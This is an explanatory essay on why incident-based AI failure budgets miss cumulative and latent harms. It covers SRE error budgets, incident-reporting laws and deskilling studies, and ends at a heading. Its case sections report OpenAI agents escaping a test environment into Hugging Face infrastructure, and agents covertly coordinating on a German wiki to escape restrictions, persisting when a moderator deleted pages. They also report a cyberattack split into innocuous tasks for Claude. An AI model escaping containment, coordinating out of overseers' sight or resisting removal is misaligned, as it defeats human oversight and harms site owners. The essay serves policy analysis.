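# Why incident-based failure budgets undercount cumulative and latent AI harms

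## What a failure budget is and how incidents are charged to it

A failure budget is the total amount of failure, measured in points, that a system may cause in a set period before a consequence follows, such as a halt to new releases. An incident is any event that meets the budget's definition of a failure, and each incident uses up some of the points. The idea comes from engineers of large web services, who accept that no service runs perfectly and that the last fraction of reliability costs more than it returns. Applied to AI systems, a failure budget would let a company or a regulator judge safety by how many points have been used and how many are left.

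A budget of this kind may give almost no weight to cumulative and latent harm. Cumulative harm is large in total, although each event that contributes to it is small. Latent harm occurs or is discovered well after the event that caused it. How much of this harm a budget misses depends on how it records incidents and adds them up.

### The error budget in software engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's practice of putting software engineers in charge of running large online services. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's first book on SRE, presents the error budget as an agreement between two teams with opposed incentives. Product developers get credit for new features and want to release code as often as they can. Reliability engineers are responsible for outages, roughly 70% of which are caused by code changes, according to Thurgood (2018) in *Example Error Budget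 Policy*. The two teams therefore agree in advance on a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. Developers may release code until the budget runs out, after which releases stop for a time and the effort goes into testing and repair.

A 99.9% target over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, allows about 43 minutes of total failure. Partial failure uses up the same allowance more slowly. According to Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, an error rate of 1% exhausts it in three days, and a steady 0.1% takes exactly thirty. Google mostly counts requests instead of minutes, because a service that runs all over the world is almost never completely down. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* gives the budget as one minus the target, multiplied by the number of eligible events in the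 period. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks under a 99.9% target can therefore fail up to 1,000 of them.

Under a rolling window, failures stop counting against the budget once the window has moved past them. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends a four-week window. Suppose a service has a budget of 43 minutes over a 30-day window and fails completely for 30 minutes on 1 March. It has about 13 minutes left for most of the month. On 31 March the outage leaves the window and the full 43 minutes are available again, even if nobody has repaired anything or compensated anyone. A calendar window instead resets the whole budget at the end of each month or quarter. Google objects that users do not forget a large outage on the last day of a month just because a new month has begun. The same objection applies to a rolling window once the outage has left it.

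Under Thurgood's template, if a service has exceeded its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except the most urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review. Related failures also count together, so if a single class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must give it top priority in the next quarterly plan.

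An error budget counts every failed request, however trivial, so a slow accumulation of errors uses it up as surely as an outage does. A safety budget can easily lose this feature. Google recommends a low-priority alert when a service uses 10% of its budget in three days, because errors at that rate typically go unnoticed. The error budget therefore captures cumulative failure well, but it misses any failure that nobody has defined as one. In Google's worked example, a mobile game, only responses with a server-error code count against availability, and every other response counts as a success. A wrong answer that arrives on time is not charged to the budget unless the team has set up a separate measure of correctness, and the errors of AI systems often take this form.

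### From counting errors to weighing harm

Google measures failure by unplanned downtime, partly to keep the problem tractable. It acknowledges that failures can also cause user dissatisfaction, harm and loss of trust, and that some such effects are very hard to measure. The same chapter gives an example of what this measure leaves out. In an application that stores contacts, one fault may stop profile pictures from loading, while another may show a user's private contacts to someone else. Both faults could produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it right to take the whole service down to stop the leak.

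In a safety budget, each incident has a severity score, which is the number of points it takes from the allowance. Software teams already do part of this. Google advises setting separate targets for separate classes of request, and treats a billing request as more important than a routine check for notifications. Aviation goes much further. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects numerical limits from several industries, including US guidance for airliners that ties the permitted probability of a failure to its effects. A minor failure, which slightly increases the crew's workload, is permitted at a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 per flight hour. A catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft, must be rarer than one in a billion. The ceiling drops by a factor of 100 at each step from minor to major to hazardous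 to catastrophic. A points system with the same proportions would charge one point for a minor failure and a million for a catastrophic one. The analogy is imperfect because the aviation limits apply to a design before it flies, whereas a budget charges failures after they happen.

Moving from errors to points also changes how the budget scales and how failures are detected. An error budget is a percentage of requests, so it grows with traffic, while an allowance of 100 points stays the same however much people use the system. An error budget also rests on automatic monitoring, which Google values because it is neutral between the two teams. A severity score needs somebody to notice an event, judge it a failure and estimate the damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather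 than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. The paper adds that companies running AI systems may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, and then depend on reports from the people affected.

Software teams already use error budgets for availability. As far as public rules go, a safety budget for AI, with points and severity weights, is still only a proposal. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, but none of these laws sets a budget that those incidents count against. A developer may keep such a budget internally, but would have no common scale for it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time.

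### The charge as a formula

Plain error budgets and severity-weighted budgets both fit one formula. The charge is the sum, over all recorded incidents, of the severity score multiplied by a time weight:

charge = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

Here n is the number of recorded incidents, s is the severity score of each, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on time. The system passes if the charge does not exceed a limit, L. In Google's availability budget, every failed request has a score of 1 and a weight of 1 while it is in the window. With a 99.9% target, L is 0.1% of the period's requests.

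Whoever designs a budget makes four choices inside this sum. The argument that budgets undercount slow and late harm takes each choice to go a particular way, which gives it four premises:

- Unit: the sum runs over separate events, and only over those large enough to record.
- Score: s reflects the immediate damage, as it stands when somebody records the incident.
- Window: harm must occur and become known within a fixed period, the reporting window, to enter the sum at all.
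- Discount: w falls with time. Under recency decay an incident counts for less the longer ago it happened. Under social discounting future harm has a lower present value than equal harm today.

A budget does not have to work this way. Google's error budget, for example, sets no minimum size for a failed request, and it counts each failure in full throughout a four-week window and not at all afterwards. The argument therefore applies to a given budget only to the extent that its designers made these choices, and a budget's window can be open to criticism even if its unit is sound.

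### What laws and databases count as an incident

An incident can be charged to a failure budget only if somebody has recorded it. For AI systems, the definitions that guide recording come largely from reporting laws and public incident databases.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has one of the broadest definitions of an incident. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines an incident as an actual harm and a "hazard" as a potential danger. The full definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, covers an event, a circumstance or a "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets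 no minimum size for the harm, and because it covers a series of events, it can include harm that occurs in many parts.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but a higher threshold. Any death or infringement of the law on fundamental rights counts. Other harm to health, and harm to property or the environment, must be "serious", and disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible".

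California's Senate Bill 53 is much narrower. It concerns frontier models, which it defines by the computing power that went into their training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), or their alteration or theft, where this results in death or bodily injury;
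- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and thresholds.

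Public databases use broader criteria. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, which, read literally, excludes harm that builds up gradually.

California's legal duty to report critical safety incidents took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's duty does not start until 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours instead of 15 days.

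Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

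Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those in the sensitive uses the Act lists, with deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the duty's start date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety law (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to apply to few, if any, systems before December 2027.

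These rules all concern recording a failure or reporting it to an authority, and a developer could file any number of reports without using up a budget. They still affect what a budget can count, because anyone who sets one up is likely to start with the incidents that people already have to report. In California and New York, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to quantify the damage, let alone damage that is still growing, so a severity score would have to come from somewhere else.

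Mengesha and colleagues observe that incident databases built on news reports over-represent acute and dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. Severity weights fitted to these records would have the same bias. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many. The question can stay open in a database, but a failure budget's total depends on the answer.

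### A hypothetical budget with three harms

A hypothetical company runs an AI service that completes 10 million tasks a month. Its failure budget is 100 points per 90 days, where one point represents $1,000 of immediate damage. If charges exceed the budget, the company halts new releases. It does not log events worth less than one point. In one 90-day period, the service causes three harms.

Harm A is an outage. It costs $60,000, and engineers repair it the same day.

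Harm B is a $20 error in one of every 1,000 tasks. Over 90 days, the service completes 30 million tasks and makes 30,000 of these errors, causing $600,000 of damage. Each error is worth 0.02 points, too few for it to be logged.

Harm C is a flaw that an AI agent (a model working through a longer task on its own) writes into code that many programs share. The flaw immediately costs $1,000, and the company logs one point. An attacker exploits it 540 days later and causes another $2 million of damage.

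| Harm | Points charged | Damage within the 90 days | Damage in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| B: small repeated error | 0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| C: flaw in shared code | 1 | $1,000 | $2,001,000 |
| Total | 61 | $661,000 | $2,661,000 |

The recorded incidents total 61 points, 39 below the limit, so the service passes. At the budget's rate of $1,000 a point, the damage within the period came to 661 points and the eventual damage to 2,661, more than 26 times the limit. Reporting laws would not cover the uncounted damage, because none of the harms involves an injury and even harm C stays far below the $1 billion threshold in California and New York. A plain error budget would have done better on harm B. Its one error per 1,000 tasks is exactly what a 99.9% target permits, so harm B would have used up the whole allowance if the company had measured correctness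 the way Google measures availability.

Harm B is cumulative and harm C is latent, and the budget misses them for unrelated reasons. All of harm B happens within the 90 days, so someone could estimate the total before the period closed by checking a sample of the service's output and multiplying the error rate by the volume of output. Harm C is a single event, which the budget records without the other $2 million because that damage has not happened yet. To count it, the company would have to find the flaw and foresee the attack, or return to the entry later. A harm can also be both cumulative and latent, as when an agent copies a trivial flaw into thousands of programs and nobody notices for two years.

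## Counting by event: how many small harms disappear

Harm B does ten times as much damage as the outage but uses none of the budget, because each error falls below the company's one-point threshold for logging. A per-event threshold depends on the first of the four premises, that failures are separate events and a company can decide whether to record each one without considering the others.

### How the threshold produces a zero

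Without the threshold, the 30,000 errors in harm B would total 600 points, six times the whole budget. With it, each error counts as zero, so the total is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 or 0.1 points changes nothing, but at 0.02 points, the score of a single error, all 600 points count. Real errors vary in severity, so a real budget would catch the few severe ones. The share of the damage it missed would depend on how much came from minor errors.

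The total also depends on what the company counts as one event. If the errors are spread evenly over time, the service makes about 14 an hour and 333 a day.

| What counts as one event | Damage per event | Points charged over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One error | $20 | 0 |
| All errors in an hour | about $278 | 0 |
| All errors in a day | about $6,667 | 600 |
| All errors with the same cause | $600,000 | 600 |

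The service and its customers are the same in every row. Only the bookkeeping differs.

The company already groups small losses when it logs harm A. The $60,000 outage could easily consist of 3,000 customers losing $20 each, but engineers would log one incident rather than 3,000 events of 0.02 points each, because they see that the losses share a cause and happen in one afternoon. Harm B may also have a single cause, such as a flaw in the model, but its effects appear one at a time over three months, and nothing prompts anyone to group them.

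One good argument for a threshold is that keeping records costs money. If a reviewer is paid $60 an hour and needs ten minutes for each error, reviewing all of harm B would cost $300,000, half as much as the damage itself. Thousands of trivial entries could also make a serious one easy to miss. These are good reasons not to investigate every $20 error, but they don't justify recording the total as zero, because the company could estimate it from a sample.

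### When small harms affect one another

Each error in Harm B costs $20 regardless of what happened before it, so the total is $20 times the number of errors, and removing the threshold is enough to count it correctly. Other small harms interact, so their total can be quite different from the sum of the harms taken separately.

Harms compound when earlier events make later ones worse. Suppose the service reuses its own past output, so new errors build on old ones and the cost of an error rises by 2% a day. By day 90, an error costs about $117 and the total damage is roughly $1.65 million instead of $600,000. The charge is still zero, because $117 is only 0.12 points, which is too small to log. If nobody stepped in, the first error large enough to log would come on day 199, after more than $16 million of damage.

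With a threshold effect, errors cause no visible harm until their total reaches a critical level. Suppose the errors go into a client's accounts, which remain usable until they contain 20,000 wrong entries and then cost $600,000 to rebuild. If each error is scored by the damage it causes when it happens, the first 19,999 score zero and the next scores 600 points. The budget counts the full damage, but only on day 60, when it is too late to prevent. It also attributes all of it to one error that was no worse than the others.

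Even a careful sum of individual scores may misstate the harm from conversations with a chatbot. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more once someone combines them. The order of events also matters, because a later reply can correct an earlier mistake, and adding up the scores would then overstate the harm.

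### Can anyone ignore an imperceptible contribution?

The philosopher Derek Parfit describes an extreme version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, wired to a machine, and each turns the switch on that machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but together the turns take the victim from mild to severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

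Someone who scored the new arrangement one button press at a time would record zero harm for each of the thousand presses, even though together they left a thousand people in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody on its own.

Shelly Kagan disputed the set-up in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), arguing that if no single turn of the switch changed how the victim felt, a thousand turns could not. He concluded that at least one turn must make a difference and that, since no torturer knows which, every turn carries some expected harm. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that a series of steps can lead from mild to severe pain without any single step changing how the victim feels. This dispute over what makes each act wrong matters less for a failure budget, because neither Parfit's view nor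 Kagan's allows a score of zero for the whole series.

Harm B is an easier case than Parfit's torturers because a customer can notice losing $20. The company is ignoring a harm that is small but perceptible. Parfit also stipulates that the machines cause the pain, whereas for many suspected AI harms, causation is in doubt.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), using the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Travellers took the car, the bus or the plane whenever it suited them, and relied on the train in bad weather. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too little revenue, and it withdrew the service. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they would pay to keep it.

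A per-event threshold has the same effect on a company's decisions. A person or software decides 30,000 times that a $20 error isn't worth logging, but nobody decides whether the $600,000 total is acceptable. It might be, because harm B averages two cents a task over 30 million tasks, and customers may gain far more than that from the service. But the company can only judge that if it knows the total.

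### Accumulative risk and trajectory neglect

Some writers on AI safety apply the same reasoning to existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening political institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. People class most of these disruptions as social or ethical risks, including manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and insecure systems.

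This account combines compounding with a threshold effect. A failure budget might count the direct damage from each larger disruption as it occurred, but it would not include the loss of resilience. Failures could therefore appear to be within budget until shortly before the collapse.

Kasirzadeh defends the hypothesis through systems analysis and leaves estimating any critical threshold to other work. Without a rough idea of where that threshold is, nobody can say how many points a given disruption should count for. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to distrust a score of zero, but it doesn't provide a replacement figure.

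On a smaller scale, Li and colleagues consider a person who uses an AI system every day. Their "trajectory neglect" thesis is that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider.

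Removing the per-event threshold would not help here because, unlike the errors in harm B, each of these replies is acceptable and would score zero. To find the harm, somebody would have to examine the whole sequence and its effect on the user.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. It leaves no obvious artefact for a reviewer to copy and inspect. Its causes are hard to separate, since a user who becomes more isolated may be using the assistant because they are isolated. Measuring it also requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a study length, which testing single outputs does not.

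They present the example as an illustration and say that research on social media can suggest mechanisms to investigate but cannot establish that repeated AI use is harmful. A change in a user is not harm in itself, since people often seek advice in order to change. They also do not rank all accumulative risks above existential threats. They object to inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. A company that took an unspent failure budget as proof of safety would be making the same inference.

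### One episode, several counts

In 2026 OpenAI's agents caused an episode made up of thousands of small events. On 24 May they made their first successful edit to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. By the time the editing stopped on 22 June, they had left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. With other sites included, the total was about 18,000 posts. These figures come from a report led by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

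The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers, sources, and ways of getting out of their restricted environment. Seetharaman and Satter, who broke the story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report that a moderator began deleting pages in June and the agents responded by creating backups. Each post was useful because other agents could read it and build on it, so the posts compounded.

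OpenAI knew of the episode for weeks before Reuters reported it, and did not disclose it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the company's explanation. OpenAI had followed its security procedures after the July breach of Hugging Face because that breach affected the security of both companies, and it disclosed the breach the next day. It considered the wiki edits misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and similar to examples it had already published. It said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question. According to a news-agency report carried by NDTV, OpenAI did not consider the activity a security incident. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site were attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that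 description.

Sources disagree on how many incidents this was. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists one. The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries for the same events, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026). Both are machine-written and misdate the episode, to 2024 and 2023 respectively. OpenAI counted no security incidents. A budget that charged a fixed number of points per incident could therefore charge for the same 17,000 posts once, twice or not at all.

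Small events are also easy to overlook. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages over several weeks. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most of these finds are only a handful of posts each and much of the activity lacks independent confirmation.

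The wiki episode is good evidence that incident counts are unstable, but it does little to show that the missing incidents add up to large losses. The site was almost unused, and the known harm to others was mainly a moderator's lost time. Even if a failure budget counted the damage from every post, the total would probably be small. The episode matters more because it showed that the agents cooperated to get around restrictions and persisted when a human tried to stop them.

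The episode is also hard to fit into reporting rules, for similar reasons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the European Commission received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. In the same article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, says that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events.

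OpenAI then published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, together with six reports. The company said the reports describe individual instances and should not be used as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. Outsiders therefore learn more about single events than before, but cannot use the reports to calculate how often such events occur.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make a similar complaint about EU guidance on high-risk AI systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, they object that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one occurrence and one line of cause and effect. Their best example is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and did not reveal their purpose, and Anthropic's model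 Claude carried them out. They argue that the draft would not clearly make the attack reportable, because the harm came from the combination of tasks. Their example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when trading systems reacting to one another wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, is less helpful because the harm was impossible to miss, even though it involved many interacting events.

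The criticism concerns a draft, and the wording is easy to fix. The OECD's definition of an incident already includes a series of events. But people may still fail to notice that scattered events belong to a series, however the definition is worded.

### Harm with no event to record

In some cases there may be no faulty output to log. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used software to detect growths in the colon during examinations performed when it was off. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

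*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives figures from the study, which covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

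At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The confidence interval for that shortfall runs from about 10 to 68. Nobody can say which patients make up the difference, because the other 503 examinations found nothing, and most of those results were presumably correct. The AI system was not running during any of those examinations, so a failure budget for the software would have recorded no incident, however low its threshold.

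It is unclear whether the AI caused the decline. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend could explain some or all of it. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested workload as another possible cause, because the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The investigators, quoted in The Hospitalist, thought that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since all the participants had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

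A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the investigators took it away. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres 28.3% of the time before using AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn, a difference well within what chance could produce. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that change was also not statistically significant after adjustment.

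The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unassisted performance fell, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but a hospital that kept using it would still face the problem. The Norwegian trial also has limits, since polyp size is a less well-validated measure than adenoma detection and some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Its estimate for the experienced group is compatible with a modest decline in the odds of detection, but not with one as large as the Polish study found. The evidence so far makes a temporary effect during regular use plausible but gives little support for a permanent one.

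Chatbot conversations raise a comparable difficulty on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated, privacy-preserving analysis to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads a user to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Examples included replies that endorsed a user's belief that they were being persecuted, and complete scripts for personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

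Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was considerably higher in areas such as relationships. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, the hypothetical company's 10 million monthly tasks would include 5,000 such cases. Sharma and colleagues also found that the prevalence had risen over time, and that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more disempowerment potential. People seldom complain about a conversation they liked, so a company that relied on complaints would log few of these cases.

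The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Its transcripts cannot show what users went on to believe or do, or whether they would have done the same without Claude. The classification depends on automated judgements about subjective matters, and results for Claude's consumer users may not apply to other systems. The rise over time has several possible explanations, including changes in who uses the model and for what. Converting these rates into points would require a further study that followed the users.

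### Does a charge need proof of causation?

A critic could accept the arithmetic but object that adding up thousands of tiny harms makes sense only if the system caused them. For many alleged harms, nobody has shown that it did. A budget that counted them could halt a useful product over harms that merely coincided with its use.

The evidence from chatbots partly supports this objection. Li and colleagues cite a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who used the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so the association does not show that more use made them worse off.

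But the objection fails for harm B, because the company can identify each wrong output and the customer who lost $20 because of it. Causation is as clear as it is for the outage, yet the threshold still excludes the damage. Much of the harm that a per-event threshold excludes is probably of this ordinary kind, such as wrong prices, faulty summaries and misfiled documents.

Even when no one can tell whether AI caused a particular harm, a study may still show that it caused harm across a group. A trial that randomly assigned AI to some endoscopists could show how much it lowered their unassisted detection rate, without identifying any patient whose adenoma a doctor missed because of it. Reviewers could then count the estimated total against the budget. Until such evidence exists, they could in principle count a fraction of the suspected total. If they thought there was a one-in-three chance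 that AI caused the Polish decline, they might count 13 missed patients instead of 39.

With fractions of this kind, developers and reliability engineers could argue endlessly about whether the chance was one in three or one in ten, whereas they cannot argue with monitoring data. It seems better to leave unproven harms out of the charge and list them beside it as unknown. Li and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty about a concern should lead to a suitable study and should not automatically lower its priority.

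### Do slow harms belong to other instruments?

The other objection is that a failure budget is meant to support quick decisions about releases, not to cover everything. Product regulators, professional bodies and social scientists have the time and methods to deal with slow changes, and their remedies may be more suitable. For example, a hospital could schedule regular sessions without the colonoscopy software, whereas halting the software's releases would not restore anyone's skill.

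This is largely convincing in the endoscopists' case. Pedersen and colleagues took their data from Gastronet, Norway's national registry of colonoscopy quality. Such a registry can reveal a decline in detection whatever the cause, which no budget attached to one piece of software could do. Long-term studies of chatbot users also take longer than a typical release cycle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such research is costly and may delay useful systems. They would ask for more evidence about a persistent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task. They also warn that detecting a harmful pattern can require sensitive personal histories, which is a reason not to make every developer collect them just to calculate a points total.

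But a division of labour only works if the other instrument exists. The wiki edits, for example, did not count as a security incident for OpenAI, did not clearly fit any category in the EU code, and, by Johnston's reading, were outside US transparency law.

No mechanism is better suited to harm B than the budget. A customer who loses $20 is unlikely to sue or write to a regulator, and no registry collects such losses. The company already has the outputs, and pausing releases while engineers fix the fault is a suitable remedy.

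## Scoring by immediate damage: harms that grow after the score is set

After a company logs an incident, someone has to decide how many points to assign it. Harm C's score of one point is accurate when the company logs it, but the score is still one point after the attack on day 540. A budget that works this way assumes the second premise, that the damage visible at first report fairly measures an incident's severity.

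### Damage as a function of time

Let D(t) be the total damage, in points, that an event has caused by t days after it happened. If the company sets the score on day r, it charges D(r). The eventual total, D(∞), is the level at which D(t) settles once the event has no more damage to do. The charge then falls short of the full damage by

shortfall = D(∞) − D(r).

For harm A, D(t) reaches 60 on the day of the outage and stays there, so the shortfall is zero. Each $20 error in harm B also does all its damage at once, so its score would be 0.02 points whether it was set early or late. The budget misses harm B only because of the logging threshold. For harm C, however, D(t) is 1 for the first 539 days and 2,001 from day 540, so any score set before the attack is 2,000 points too low, which is 20 times the whole 90-day budget.

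Waiting a little longer before scoring would help with some harms. A leaked customer list might do almost no damage in the first week, then more each month as fraudsters use it, and then level off as people change their details. A reviewer who waited two months would capture part of that damage and could guess at the rest from the trend. But Harm C would score one point after a week, a month or 90 days, and the early figures show no trend from which to predict the jump.

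### Why the errors do not cancel out

Every severity score is uncertain, but when a budget adds up many scores, most of the errors can cancel. Suppose a company logs 100 incidents that each did 10 points of damage, and its reviewers are typically wrong by three points, as often too high as too low. The true total is 1,000 points, and the sum of the scores will usually be within about 30 points, or 3%, of that.

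Errors from early scoring are almost always underestimates. Damage already done rarely shrinks, so D(t) nearly always stays level or rises, and D(r) is almost never more than D(∞). Suppose the company logs 100 flaws like the one in harm C, each with $1,000 of immediate damage, and attackers eventually exploit one of them. The logged total is 100 points, but the eventual damage is 2,100 points. With 1,000 flaws and ten exploited, both totals would be ten times larger, and the log would still be too low by a factor of 21.

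Harm sometimes shrinks after the score is set. For example, a bank may freeze a fraudulent payment and return the money. First estimates can also be too high, as when engineers assume that an outage hit every customer and later find that it hit half of them. But errors in estimating past damage can go either way, while latent damage can only add to the total.

If the company knew that attackers would exploit one flaw in 100, it could remove the bias on the first day by charging each flaw its expected damage:

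0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 21 points.

It would score 99 of the flaws 20 points too high and the other 1,980 points too low, and the total would be the correct 2,100. The 1% is hard to estimate, because the estimate has to come from flaws old enough to have done all their damage, and AI agents have not been writing shared code for long. The estimate also matters a great deal to developers, because five such flaws would use up the whole budget before they had together caused more than $5,000 of damage.

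Work on AI incident data contains examples of both kinds of error. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the database's human curators also disagree with one another about the same incident. Nothing in either paper suggests that these disagreements are consistently in one direction, so they are probably closer to noise. Missing harm, however, makes totals too low, because a database can hold only what somebody has reported. Mengesha and colleagues label the harm trends from their automated method as lower-bound estimates.

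### What existing scales would give harm C

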